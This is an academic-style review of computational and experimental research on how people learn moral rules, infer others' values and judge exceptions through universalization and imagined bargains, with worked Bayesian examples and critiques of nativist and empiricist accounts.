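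| Rules taught | Adults: "permissible" (1–6) | Adults: "forbidden" (1–6) | Children who said "not okay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 | 23 of 34 |
| Two prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 | 10 of 35 |
| Two obligations | 4.02 | 2.68 | 23 of 33 |

The adults changed their closure principle completely based on two sentences. The story's wording helped them because it made clear that the rule book had only two rules. Parents do not give children a complete list of rules, so children at home have less reason to infer anything from what a rule leaves out.

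The children's answers were less clear-cut. The result for permissions fell just short of statistical significance, and in the prohibition group the older children were much more likely than the younger ones to say that the green barn was okay. After learning obligations, most children thought the green barn was off limits, while adults tended to think that a mouse who had met its obligations could go where it liked. The adults' average rating for "permissible" was not reliably above the midpoint of the scale, however. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children enforce norms strictly, or confuse what one ought to do with what one can do. They also suggest that American adults may infer liberty here because they value individual choice, in which case adults in stricter cultures might answer more like the children.

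Neither age group inferred that Marky had to visit the green barn, whichever rules they had learned. This result does not explain how people come to recognize obligations that nobody has taught them, such as a duty to help a particular stranger.

### Consensus as evidence

Learners must also decide whether a moral claim holds for everyone or only relative to a place or a standard. In an analogy that May recounts from Nichols's book, a child in Australia learns that July is a winter month. She might assume this is true everywhere until she hears people in films call July a summer month. The best explanation of the disagreement is that both sides are right about their own hemisphere.

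Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational learners and metaethics*, argued that people reason about morality in the same way. Earlier research had found that people who see wide agreement about a moral claim also tend to think it universally true. That correlation could arise because people who think a claim is universally true assume that others agree with them. But several experiments by Ayars and Nichols indicated that people do use consensus to infer whether a claim is universally true.

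Suppose ten people from ten different communities judge a claim. If the claim is universally true, each accepts it with probability 0.9. If its truth depends on standards that vary between communities, each accepts it with probability 0.5. When nine of the ten accept it, the evidence favours the universal reading by (0.9/0.5)^9 × (0.1/0.5), or about 40 to 1. An even split favours the relative reading by about 165 to 1. The calculation works only if the ten come from different communities. The Australian child's neighbours would all agree about July under either reading, so she learns almost nothing about the rest of the world from their agreement. A child who has met only people from her own village learns equally little from their agreement about whether its moral rules hold elsewhere.

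In the last of the 2020 experiments, people who rejected universalism about a claim still regarded highly unusual positions as mistaken, so they did not treat all opinions as equally good. This is also a sensible view of the seasons, since whether July is in summer depends on the hemisphere, but it is not in spring in either one.

### The case for an innate moral grammar

Mikhail modeled his theory on linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued that children acquire a grammar much richer than the sentences they hear could teach them, and inferred that they are born with part of it. *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) is an early statement of the moral version. In *Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, Mahlmann (2023) says this research aims to find principles that generate moral judgments, are specific to moral thinking, and are the same in all humans.

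The theory holds that children are born with a faculty for acquiring rules of a certain form, not with knowledge of their community's rules. The argument for this, known as the poverty of the stimulus, starts from the complexity of ordinary judgments. In one case, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. In another, the bystander stops the trolley by pushing a man in front of it. Each choice saves five people and kills one, yet most people accept diverting the trolley and condemn pushing the man. Mikhail argues that to judge this way, people must represent which events are ends, which are means and which are side effects, and must recognize the push as battery, or harmful contact without consent. Parents do not teach their children these distinctions, and many adults who apply them cannot state them, so Mikhail concludes that they must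 come from the child's own mind.

The child also has to infer what other people intend. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) propose that people do this with a "good intention prior". When an action has both a good and a bad effect, they presume that the person acting intended only the good one, unless there is evidence otherwise. In Nichols's explanation of double effect, a learner notices that every condemned harm was intended, which requires first distinguishing intended harms from foreseen ones.

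A critical review of *Rational Rules* sets out the nativist objections to Nichols's theory. It praises the book as the most creative response to moral nativism in decades, but argues that the theory assumes too much, because the learner already has the concepts of an agent, an intention, a cause and a wrong, a set of candidate rules, and the statistical skill to choose among them. The review also objects that Nichols shows how children might learn moral rules, not how they do. Nativists usually argue that learning theories are improbable given the facts of child development, not that they are logically impossible, so showing that learning is possible does not answer them.

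The review's most specific complaint is that Nichols oversimplifies what children learn. A normal child learns prohibitions of murder, assault, theft and fraud. The child also learns justifications and excuses such as self-defence, mistake of fact, duress and provocation, a duty to rescue, a ban on unreasonable risk (the law of negligence), and the principle of double effect. According to the review, the book and its experiments do not show that anyone could learn the more complex of these from the examples around them.

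Nichols's use of the size principle accounts for only part of the doctrine of double effect. The full doctrine also requires that the good outweigh the harm, and Mikhail's version adds the condition that no better alternative was available. A learner cannot infer either condition by counting violations of a ban on intended harm.

### The empiricist answer

Nichols denies that the stimulus is poor. According to May, he thinks children have plenty of data from which to infer basic moral rules and their typical features. He also describes the learning procedures in his theory as domain-general, meaning people use them for other subjects too. This partly answers the complaint about concepts. A child needs the ideas of an agent, a cause and an intention to understand why her brother went to the fridge, so these ideas may be innate without being part of a moral faculty. The concept of a wrong is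 harder to explain this way.

Other critics of nativism question its evidence more directly. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate*, accepts that people everywhere have moral rules but is not persuaded by the evidence that morality is innate. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes the view that people genetically inherit a psychology specialized for norms. Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, find little evidence for a moral version of Chomsky's "principles and parameters", in which everyone has the same principles, and experience selects among a few options. But they also think people learn some moral norms so easily that the brain must be prepared for them somehow.

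Children do get evidence about many of the excuses on the review's list. "He hit me first", "I didn't mean to" and "she made me do it" are claims of provocation, accident and duress, and a child quickly finds out which ones adults accept. The size principle can also help a learner infer exceptions. If a fifth of all blows are in self-defence, a ban on hitting that exempts self-defence covers 80% of the cases a total ban covers. Ten condemned blows, none in self-defence, favour the rule with the exception by (1/0.8)^10, or about 9 to 1.

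But the same reasoning also supports silly exceptions. If none of the ten blows fell on a Tuesday, they favour a rule that permits hitting on Tuesdays over one without that exception, by (7/6)^10, or nearly 5 to 1. Children don't take that rule seriously, so they must already regard self-defence as a much better candidate for an exception than the day of the week. The size principle cannot explain why, and the nativists have identified a real gap here.

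Overhypotheses, which are general expectations about what rules are like, could fill part of this gap. A child who finds that "I didn't mean to" helps after a broken cup, a spilled drink and a trodden foot can expect it to help with the next rule as well. If no rule she has met depended on the day of the week, she can also expect that the next one won't. The study of strict liability laws supports this idea, because it shows people using some laws to infer whether an accident would violate another rule. However, its participants already understood what an accident was, so the study shows how people learn that a consideration matters, not how they acquire the concept.

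### Predictions that separate the accounts

Much of the existing evidence fits both theories. Nativists can accept that adults revise an innate expectation after three contrary rules. Finding that people everywhere favour act-based rules also does little to decide between the theories. Nichols thinks such rules are easier to follow and enforce, so most societies would have them and most children would learn to expect them. May points out that nativists can use the same advantage to explain why the bias evolved.

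Differences between children would be more informative. In some families an older child looks after the younger ones and is blamed when they come to harm. That child hears many more complaints about omissions than an only child. If the act-based bias is an overhypothesis, it should be weaker in these children than in only children, even for rules that have nothing to do with childcare. If the bias is innate and experience adjusts only particular rules, both groups should have the same expectations of a new rule.

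Age provides a less decisive test. A learned bias should grow as children learn more rules, and the bias toward natural liberty does increase between the ages of four and six. But innate abilities can also mature late. And a bias that appears early could still be learned, because in the simulations by Kemp and colleagues a general pattern can become clear before the particular facts do.

Researchers could also compare how easily children learn different overhypotheses. A general-purpose learner with no relevant experience should need about as many examples to expect consequence-based rules as to expect act-based ones, and the same should be true for the rules of a game. A moral faculty of the kind Mikhail describes should make some overhypotheses much easier to learn than others, but only for moral rules. Young children would be the best participants, since adults' long experience with act-based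 rules would produce the same asymmetry even without such a faculty.

Moral distinctions are hardest for empiricists to explain when children have little evidence for them. If recordings of family life contained almost nothing that distinguished harm as a means from harm as a side effect, yet children agreed about new cases, the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument would be strong for that distinction. May suggests that artificial intelligence could provide a further test, because Nichols's theory would lose support if AI systems failed to learn moral rules under the conditions children face. Today's language models do not meet those conditions, since they learn from far more words than any child hears. If a system learned the rules from no more evidence than a child gets, that would show the evidence is rich enough for some learner, though children might still learn in another way.

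## Inferring a whole moral theory from other people's choices

A child who has learned rules such as "no biting" knows that certain acts are wrong, but not whose interests should come first when they conflict. Communities disagree about this. Some regard giving a job to one's brother as corruption, while others would think it monstrous to hire a stranger instead. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, modelled how a child could learn such priorities by watching other people choose. They use "moral theory" to mean a weighted set of principles for how to value other people, which they accept is only one part of morality.

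### From weights to choices

In the model, every outcome gives each person some amount of welfare, R. A selfish person cares only about her own. A person i who has a moral theory also counts the welfare of others:

U_i = (1 − γ_i) × R_i + γ_i × Σ_j (α_ij × R_j)

Here γ_i runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much she cares about others in general, α_ij is the value she places on person j, and the sum covers everyone except herself. She usually picks the option with the highest utility, but not always. Her probability of choosing option a is

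P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′))

where the sum runs over all her options. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably she takes the best option.

A learner could try to estimate α separately for every pair of people. In a community of 20 that means 380 numbers, and none of them would show how anyone values a newcomer. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead derive α from six relationships that carry moral weight:

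- self
- kin
- in-group, which can be a nationality, a religion or any other group that a culture treats as morally relevant
- all people
- direct reciprocity, between particular friends or neighbours who cooperate with each other
- indirect reciprocity, between members of a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends

Each person gives every relationship a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The weight on self fixes γ, which is 1 − w_self. The value placed on someone else is

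α_ij = φ_ij + Σ_p (w_i^p × f^p(i, j))

where w_i^p is the weight that person i gives to relationship p, and f^p(i, j) is 1 if that relationship holds between i and j and 0 if it does not. The extra term φ_ij stands for feelings about a particular person that the principles do not explain, such as a child's attachment to her mother. Twenty people now need only 120 weights, and anyone who knows how a newcomer is related to the others can work out how they will value the newcomer.

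Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.5 to self, 0.3 to kin, 0.1 to her in-group and 0.1 to all people. She can give up 2 units of welfare so that someone else gains 5. Doing nothing has a utility of 0, and helping has a utility of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × α × 5. The table uses β = 5, the value in the researchers' simulations.

| Who would gain | Value placed on them (α) | Utility of helping | Chance that she helps |
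|---|---|---|---|
| A relative in her own group | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.25 | 78% |
| A stranger in her own group | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | −0.5 | 8% |
| A stranger from another group | 0.1 | −0.75 | 2% |

The weights for different relationships add up, and three of them apply to the woman's relative. She will probably give up 2 units for this relative if the relative gains more than 4. A stranger from another group would have to gain more than 20 for her to do the same.

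### From choices back to weights

The learner has to run this calculation in reverse, using Bayes' rule to find the weights that make the observed choices likely. Suppose a learner is watching Ana, whose weights it doesn't know, and considers two theories equally probable. One is the family-centred theory in the table. The other is impartial, with a weight of 0.5 on self and 0.5 on all people, so Ana would have a 78% chance of helping any given person.

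If Ana helps a relative, the learner finds out nothing, because that choice is equally likely under both theories. If she helps a stranger from another group, the odds favour the impartial theory by about 34 to 1. The probability that she would help another such stranger, whom the learner has never seen, then rises from 40% to 76%.

One choice can also change predictions about other people's behaviour. The model assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights:

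W_i ~ Normal(W_norm^g, Σ^g)

Person i's weights vary around the average for group g, and Σ^g describes the spread. The model then rescales the weights so that they are positive and add up to 1. The group's average is an overhypothesis, which the learner infers along with the members' weights.

Suppose each group has a typical theory that 80% of its members hold, and Ben belongs to Ana's group but the learner has never observed him. After Ana's one choice, the predicted probability that Ben would help an outsider rises from 40% to 53%. The prediction for members of other groups stays at 40%, because the learner infers each group's average separately.

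Inferring the values behind a choice allows predictions that imitation does not. A boy who sees his mother favour her brother could copy her and favour his uncle. If he infers that she puts a high weight on kin, he can predict how she would treat a cousin he has never met. If he adopts that weight, he will favour his own siblings, as people in his community probably do. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that people in one culture may agree that siblings are important even though each person values different siblings.

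### What the simulated learners found out

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups of ten. The learner watched two kinds of choice. In one, an agent could accept a loss to give another agent a larger benefit. In the other, an agent chose which of two others would receive a benefit, without losing anything itself. The sizes of the losses and benefits were new each time, so no decision repeated exactly.

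The learner could see who was kin and who belonged to which group, but had to infer the reciprocal relationships. Like a child, it mostly watched its own family and group. Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, a thesis that includes the same model, lists how often it saw each agent make a choice:

| Total observations | Each of 2 relatives | Each of 8 others in the in-group | Each of 10 outsiders |
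|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 101 and 122 | 23–34 | 4–12 |
| 1,000 | 208 and 249 | 42–64 | 7–21 |
| 2,000 | 378 and 504 | 95–128 | 23–35 |

The learner quickly inferred the weights of its relatives and the rest of its in-group, but remained quite uncertain about outsiders. It also identified the cooperative community quickly, but it learned direct reciprocity slowly and made more mistakes. This makes sense because identifying the community requires only 20 answers, one for each agent, while direct reciprocity requires one for each of 190 pairs. Few of those pairs had a reciprocal relationship, and the learner rarely saw decisive evidence about any one pair.

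The learner's evidence was cleaner than what children see, although Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe it as sparse and noisy. Costs and benefits averaged about 10 units or more, and at that scale β = 5 makes errors rare. If the woman in the example could give up 10 units so that a relative gained 25, she would do it 99.8% of the time. The learner also knew exactly how much everyone stood to gain or lose. Even 500 observations, the smallest number for which the researchers show results, is a lot for a learner that has to estimate only a few weights per person.

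The simulations are therefore good evidence that the inference can work, given the right relationships and enough clear choices. They do not measure how much the group average helped, because the researchers did not test a learner that treated each agent separately. The two groups also had similar values, so a learner that wrongly applied its own group's values to outsiders would have made only small errors.

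### How learners set their own weights

Knowing what other people value does not settle what to value oneself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that learners choose their weights in two ways. The first, external alignment, moves a learner L towards the values of the people she values. She chooses weights w_L to maximize

−Σ_i α_Li × Σ_p (w_L^p − w_i^p)²

The inner sum measures how far her weights are from person i's, and α_Li measures how much she currently values that person. The best choice is an average of other people's weights, with each person counted in proportion to α_Li.

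A child who begins by valuing only her mother will therefore copy her mother's weights. If the mother has the weights in the worked example, the child then values other people too, and their weights enter the average. In a society like the simulated one, with one other relative, eight other in-group members and ten outsiders, the mother has about a third of the influence in the next round if the attachment φ is 1, 16% if it is 0.1, and 77% if it is 10. In the simulations too, strongly attached learners kept their caregivers' values, while weakly attached ones ended up close to their group's average.

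Learners can also become attached to a moral exemplar. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention Martin Luther King Jr., whose admirers took on his impartial concern for others as well as his methods of protest. They add that a demagogue can narrow people's concern in the same way.

Averaging cannot produce a value that lies outside the range of values already present. If nobody in a society cares about outsiders, external alignment will not change that. The second process, internal alignment, can. The learner now chooses weights to maximize

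−Σ_i (α_Li − Σ_p w_L^p × f^p(L, i))²

The term α_Li is how much she actually values person i, including her feelings, and the inner sum is how much she should value that person under her principles. She adjusts her principles to bring the two closer together.

Suppose a learner with the example weights forms an attachment of φ = 1 to one of the ten outsiders. Her principles give this person a value of 0.1, but she now feels 1.1. Her principles cannot distinguish this outsider from the other nine, so the best fit matches the average for all ten, which has risen from 0.1 to 0.2. Her weight on all people doubles to 0.2, her in-group weight falls to 0, and her kin weight stays at 0.3. She now values every outsider as much as an unrelated in-group member, although she is attached to only one outsider.

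Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate the process with a homophobic father who discovers that his child is gay, and with Huckleberry Finn's growing bond with Jim, who has escaped slavery. They contrast loving a saint, whose values a person can copy, with loving a sinner, whose values the person would not want to adopt. Only internal alignment explains how loving a sinner can broaden a person's concern. Hatred has the opposite effect. In the simulations, an impartial learner that came to hate one agent narrowed its principles.

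People often avoid this adjustment. The father could decide that his child is an exception, come to love his child less, live with the inconsistency, or never notice it. The formula describes how he would change his principles if he did, but does not predict whether he will. How people reason about consistency is a separate empirical question.

### Moral change over generations

The researchers then simulated a society whose members initially gave most weight to kin and in-group. In each generation, new learners watched the previous one, inferred its values, and set their own using both kinds of alignment. Some learners also formed an attachment to someone besides their caregiver.

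When these attachments formed at random, about half were to outsiders. When 5% of agents formed one in each generation, values hardly changed. At 15%, the society shifted completely to impartial principles, but only after many generations. At 25%, impartial principles were dominant after three generations.

The shift was much slower when agents formed attachments mostly to those they already interacted with. Even at 25%, impartial values overtook parochial ones only after about ten generations. Without internal alignment, values changed little at any rate of attachment. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, since external alignment only averages values. The difference between random and familiar attachments is more informative because it suggests something to look for in real societies.

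Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ask why attitudes to women and gay people have sometimes changed faster than attitudes to other races, religions and nationalities. They suggest that a lack of continued contact with these other groups may be part of the answer. A gay child can be born into any family, but people in a divided society may rarely get to know someone of another religion. This fits May's explanation of changing attitudes in the United States, though Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not fit their simulations to historical data.

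Exemplars had a different effect. An impartial exemplar who influenced 75% of agents shifted values more than one who influenced 25%. The change appeared within a generation and grew afterwards only if the exemplar continued to influence later generations, as saints do through stories and rituals.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also report a "moral ratchet effect", in which a society that started out impartial stayed impartial even when its members formed attachments mainly within their own groups. They argue that an impartial theory already values in-group members, so new attachments to them create no inconsistency. However, this does not quite follow from their formula. An attachment adds to a person's value however much weight the principles already give that person. It therefore creates an inconsistency for in-group members too, which the learner could reduce by putting more weight on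 the in-group. The stability in the simulation probably depended partly on external alignment with neighbours who were still impartial.

### Predicting answers in the Moral Machine

The model's first large test on human judgments used the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each scenario offers two outcomes, such as staying on course and killing three elderly pedestrians or swerving and killing three passengers. By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries.

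Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, replaced the six relationships with 18 features of the people and animals involved, such as being young, female or a doctor. Each respondent has a weight for every feature, and the utility of an outcome is the weighted sum of the features of those who survive. The probability of swerving is

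P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_swerve − U_stay)))

This is the earlier choice rule for two options, with β set to 1. As before, respondents' weights vary around a group average. Kim and colleagues also let the model learn which weights are correlated across respondents. If people who weight infants highly usually also weight pregnant women highly, a respondent's answer about an infant helps predict their answer about a pregnant woman.

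They selected 10,000 respondents who had each judged 13 scenarios. For groups of 4 to 128 respondents, the model learned from the first eight judgments of each person and predicted the other five. Eight yes-or-no answers cannot determine 18 weights, so the model has to fill in the rest from what it knows about the group. Kim and colleagues compared it with three simpler models:

- one set of weights for everyone, on the individual characters
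- one set of weights for everyone, on the 18 features
- separate weights for each person, with no group average

The full model's predictions improved as the group grew. The version with no group average did not improve, because other people's answers do not affect its predictions. The 2017 simulations lacked this comparison, which shows that learning about a group can improve predictions about individuals when there is little evidence about each of them.

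*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, fits a separate set of 24 weights to each country and leaves out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios. A hierarchical model could include those countries by estimating their weights partly from other countries' data.

Kim and colleagues also looked at response times in 22,451 judgments by 1,727 respondents in the United States. People took longer when the model put the probability of swerving close to one half. The model had not used response times, so this is some independent evidence that the weights capture what makes a choice difficult.

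But the experiment does not show that the model learned anyone's principles, since weights on features such as "old" and "doctor" could amount to surface rules. One respondent might save children because they have the most years left to live, and another because adults have a duty to protect them. Both would give a high weight to youth, yet they could disagree about a child with a terminal illness. The five test scenarios came from the same website as the eight training scenarios, so they could not reveal this kind of difference. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether the weights carry over to other kinds of dilemma.

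A model that only adds up separate features may also be too simple, because it cannot give weight to particular combinations of them. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), which models similar choices, includes weights for combinations of three features, such as a boy, a female doctor and a crossing signal.

### Whether people make these inferences

Other experiments test parts of the theory directly. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) asked 83 people to watch four computer-controlled characters divide payoffs and predict what each would do next. One character cared equally about both players, one cared only about itself, one wanted the other player to lose, and one wanted to lose out itself.

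A Bayesian model inferred how much weight each character gave to its own payoffs and to the other player's. It fitted participants' predictions far better than a model that never updated its beliefs or one that considered only the latest choice. It also outperformed more than 15,000 models that sorted the characters into a few types. Participants therefore seem to have tracked how much each character cared about others as a matter of degree. Stanley and colleagues caution that other ways of combining memory with new evidence might fit as well.

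In a second experiment, most participants gave positive weight to a stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. The woman in the worked example similarly counts an outsider's welfare one tenth as much as her own.

People can also draw such conclusions from very little evidence. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, observers read about a single decision in a game show where two players either split a pot or try to steal it. They judged that players who cooperated cared less about money, and had a stronger dislike of coming out ahead, than players who did not. Kim and colleagues had proposed adding response times to their model, and *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* reports that people do use them as evidence. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), people's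 inferences about what a community requires or forbids correlated at 0.939 with the predictions of the best Bayesian model.

These results make it quite plausible that adults infer weights from other people's choices. None of the experiments tests the full theory, in which a learner infers weights on relationships, pools them across a group and then adopts some of them. They also provide little evidence about children, who would have to do all this with less experience of why people act as they do.

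### Principles supplied in advance

The learner in the 2017 model infers how much people care about kin, but it doesn't discover kinship as a morally relevant category, because Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose the six relationships, just as Kim and colleagues chose the 18 features. The empiricist therefore still faces the problem from the previous section. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave open whether the principles are innate, learned from something more abstract, or a product of cultural evolution.

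They see the same trade-off in machines. A machine with too little built-in structure would learn slowly and generalize badly, while one with too much could not represent the variety of human values. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) tries to avoid choosing features by hand. It asks a language model to propose features that distinguish one group of scenarios from another, such as whether the victim consented, and then fits a weight to each. Because the language model learned from human writing, people still supply the categories, but less directly.

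Weights on welfare may also be the wrong way to represent some effects of relationships. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) give the example of co-workers, who can be strongly invested in each other's success and still find it awkward to eat from the same dish. In their model, an action that exposes people to each other, physically or emotionally, carries a penalty that shrinks as their relationship becomes more intimate. Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, the model captured what people inferred about others' desires, surroundings and relationships. Saxe and Tenenbaum worked on both this model and the 2017 model, which has no such penalty.

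Act-based rules need a further addition. In the basic model only outcomes matter, so an agent would break a promise whenever that produced slightly more weighted welfare. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from a person's utility when an action violates a rule she cares about:

U⁰ = R − δ × D(a)

Here D(a) is how seriously action a violates the rule, and δ is how much the rule matters to her. Someone who values her would then also give some weight to her rules. The simulations do not include this penalty, and even with it, the learner would still need to find out which rules exist.

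Finally, each agent's weights are the same in every situation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that a parent may favour her own child most of the time, but has an equal duty to all the children when she chaperones a school trip. A learner who had seen her only at home would wrongly predict favouritism on the trip, unless the learner also knew what a chaperone's role requires.

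## How people use a rule's purpose in new cases

A mother who favours her own child at home but treats every child alike on a school trip understands what a chaperone is for. People apply many other rules by understanding their purpose. Customers in a deli should wait their turn, yet most would probably let a man who has dropped his soup spoon go straight to the cashier for a clean one. The size principle can explain how people learn which cases a rule covers, and weights on relationships can explain whose interests they put first. Neither explains how someone who has never thought about dropped spoons can tell that this case should be an exception.

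### What if everyone felt free to do it?

People may ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, turned this question into a mathematical model. They propose that people imagine everyone feeling free to act, rather than everyone acting. If people imagined everyone becoming a dentist, becoming one would seem wrong, since a society of only dentists would collapse. But everyone already feels free to become a dentist and few want to, so becoming one isn't wrong by this test.

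The model compares two imagined worlds. In one, everybody feels bound not to act, so nobody does. In the other, everybody feels free, so all those who want to act do so. The probability that a person judges the act acceptable is

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ × (U(0) − U(n_i)) + β))

Here n_i is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, and U(n) is the total welfare if n people act. The parameter τ sets how strongly a difference in welfare affects the judgment, and β sets how readily the person condemns the act when there is no difference.

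The researchers tested the model on threshold problems, in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but disastrous if many do. In their main story, 20 people on holiday are fishing in a lake when a powerful new hook becomes available. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three of them use it, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook. In one version, nobody else is interested in it. In the other, everyone else would like to catch more fish but has decided not to use the hook out of concern for the lake. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use it and that no rule forbids it, so his own use will do no harm.

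Of the participants, 76% judged John's use acceptable when nobody else was interested, and 44% did when everybody was. The formula reproduces these figures if the loss of the fish lowers welfare by 1, β is −1.15 and τ is 1.39. This fit is not evidence for the model, because two adjustable parameters can fit any two percentages. The evidence comes from the results after the researchers changed the story.

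Participants might have inferred a norm against the hook from the others' restraint. To test this, the researchers wrote two versions in which everyone was interested in the hook but kept to traditional methods out of personal commitment. When more than five hooks would destroy the fish, 51% of participants accepted John's use of one, compared with 93% when no number of hooks would do any damage. The neighbours behaved identically in both versions, so a norm inferred from their behaviour cannot explain the gap.

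In another version, John owns a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil. If the fishermen used the oil too, the fish would die, but his tours would go on as before. Some philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant condemn an act if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone did it, but John's would not. Participants still accepted his choice less often when the fishermen were interested in the oil (42%) than when they were not (71%). They were therefore considering everyone's welfare, and not only whether John's plan would undermine itself.

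In the most demanding test, the researchers varied how many people could use the hook before the fish died out. The fish died out at seven users for some participants and at 13 for others. Each participant judged the case with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 and 19 interested people. With eight, giving everyone permission would wipe out the fish under the lower threshold but do no harm under the higher one. Among participants whose answers varied, approval fell most sharply around the threshold they had read about, and the same values of τ and β fitted both groups well. The fit improved when the researchers replaced their idealized welfare curve with other participants' estimates of how things would turn out.

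But only 27% of participants gave answers that varied with the number of people interested. Another 55% always accepted John's use of the hook, and 18% always rejected it. The researchers fitted the model only to the 27%, so its good fit applies to a minority of adults. They had also excluded half of the 700 people they recruited because those people failed questions about the story.

Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist who described moral development in stages, thought that universalization emerged only in adults, and usually only after training in philosophy. Levine and colleagues tested this with 191 children aged 4 to 11. In one story, Jimmy wants to take a rock for his collection from a path made of rocks. Either no other child wants one, or all of them do but have decided to leave the path intact. Children were more likely to accept Jimmy's act when nobody else was interested, and the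 researchers found no reliable change with age. But the effect was small. Of the 180 children who judged both kinds of story, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 switched in the direction the model predicts, and 11 switched in the opposite direction.

People must also decide which rule to universalize. John's act fits "anyone may use the hook", but it also fits "anyone named John may use the hook" and "anyone may use the hook on July 17". Letting everyone named John use it would probably do no harm. Levine and colleagues leave open how people choose the right description. This is Goodman's problem again, because people must already know which features of an act matter before they can ask what would happen if everyone did the same.

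### Exceptions to waiting in line

In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) asked how people judge exceptions to a rule that everyone knows. They gave 301 adults reasons for cutting in line at a deli, a bathroom or airport security. The 25 reasons included a diabetic's urgent need for sugar, a customer's wish for another soda, and a flight that leaves in three hours. Participants said whether each person could skip the line and rated how this would affect the people involved.

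Approval of cutting in line varied by degrees with the reason for cutting. Awad and colleagues take this as evidence that participants were not using a simple rule, such as "cut only if you do not want the line's main service". The averages alone do not show this, because if 60% of people accept an exception and 40% reject it, each person may still be applying a simple rule of their own. The researchers acknowledge that people can also disagree about the main service. One customer may think the deli line is for buying food, and another that it is for anything that needs the cashier.

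The participants' ratings are more informative. Approval was most closely related to their ratings of how things would go if everyone in that situation cut in line. This fits universalization, but people who already find an exception reasonable may rate its consequences as mild for that reason. A model built from the ratings predicted 78.7% of individual answers correctly, the same as a standard machine-learning method, so its accuracy does not show that people reason the way it describes.

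Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, calculated the consequences themselves instead of relying on ratings. Their participants watched clips of eight computer-controlled figures collecting water on 39 maps. In each clip, one figure left the line and headed straight for the water. The researchers simulated what would happen if all eight did so, with each taking the shortest route and possibly getting in the others' way. Everyone could leave the line without trouble where water was plentiful and the ground open, but they would block each other where a narrow path led to a single well.

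The simulated results, together with the actual benefits and harms, helped predict participants' moral judgments. On one map, a figure that slipped into a narrow path increased total welfare and equality and did only slight harm, yet participants judged the act wrong. Nobody had told them what would happen if everyone left the line, so they may have worked it out. Some may instead have relied on a visible cue, since a narrow path looks like a place where people should queue.

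It is also unclear how widely people reason this way. *How universal is universalization?* notes that the evidence on rule-breaking comes from English-speaking residents of the United States.

### Imagining an agreement

Many exceptions to a rule affect one person more than a group. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) propose in *When rules are over-ruled* that people imagine the affected parties bargaining over the exception, and accept it if those parties would reach an agreement. This resembles contractualism, a family of moral theories that base right and wrong on what people would agree to.

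In the first study, a wealthy stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as paint the mailbox blue or demolish the house. Each participant judged ten such acts for a single offer, which for most participants was between $100 and $1 million. Other people estimated how much compensation an owner would want for allowing each act. Approval rose with the sum on offer and fell as the compensation an owner would want increased, as would be expected if people imagine a bargain.

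Someone who cared only about total welfare could give similar answers, so the researchers also asked where the money should go. Many participants thought Hank should give his neighbour half. In a second study, Hank can earn $1 million by painting the house of Steve, a stranger. He has also read about Carol, whose house someone else painted by mistake. Of the participants, 42% thought he should accept and pay only Steve, and nobody thought he should pay only Carol. 2% wanted him to give the money to charity, which would probably have done the most good.

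In the third study, participants learned what the neighbour was like. They more often thought Hank should paint the house and share the money if the neighbour was reasonable and would probably agree than if he was unreasonable and would probably refuse. A simpler principle, that anyone who profits from another person's property owes that person a share, could explain the earlier answers but not this difference. The difference is good evidence that some people consider what the particular person would accept.

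Imagined bargains can go wrong because the person imagining the other side's answer is often the one who wants to break the rule. Levine and colleagues give the example of someone who decides his neighbour would welcome bleach on the lawn because the neighbour never liked it anyway.

### The letter and the spirit of a rule

Many participants would not let Hank break the rule at all. In the second study, 42% thought he should turn down the million dollars, although Steve might well have welcomed a share. In the first study, 59.7% rejected every act they judged. This figure probably overstates how strict people are, because each participant saw only one offer, and someone who would not let Hank paint a mailbox for $100 might have allowed it for $1 million. When the stranger instead threatened to kill Hank's son, most participants accepted damage to the neighbour's property.

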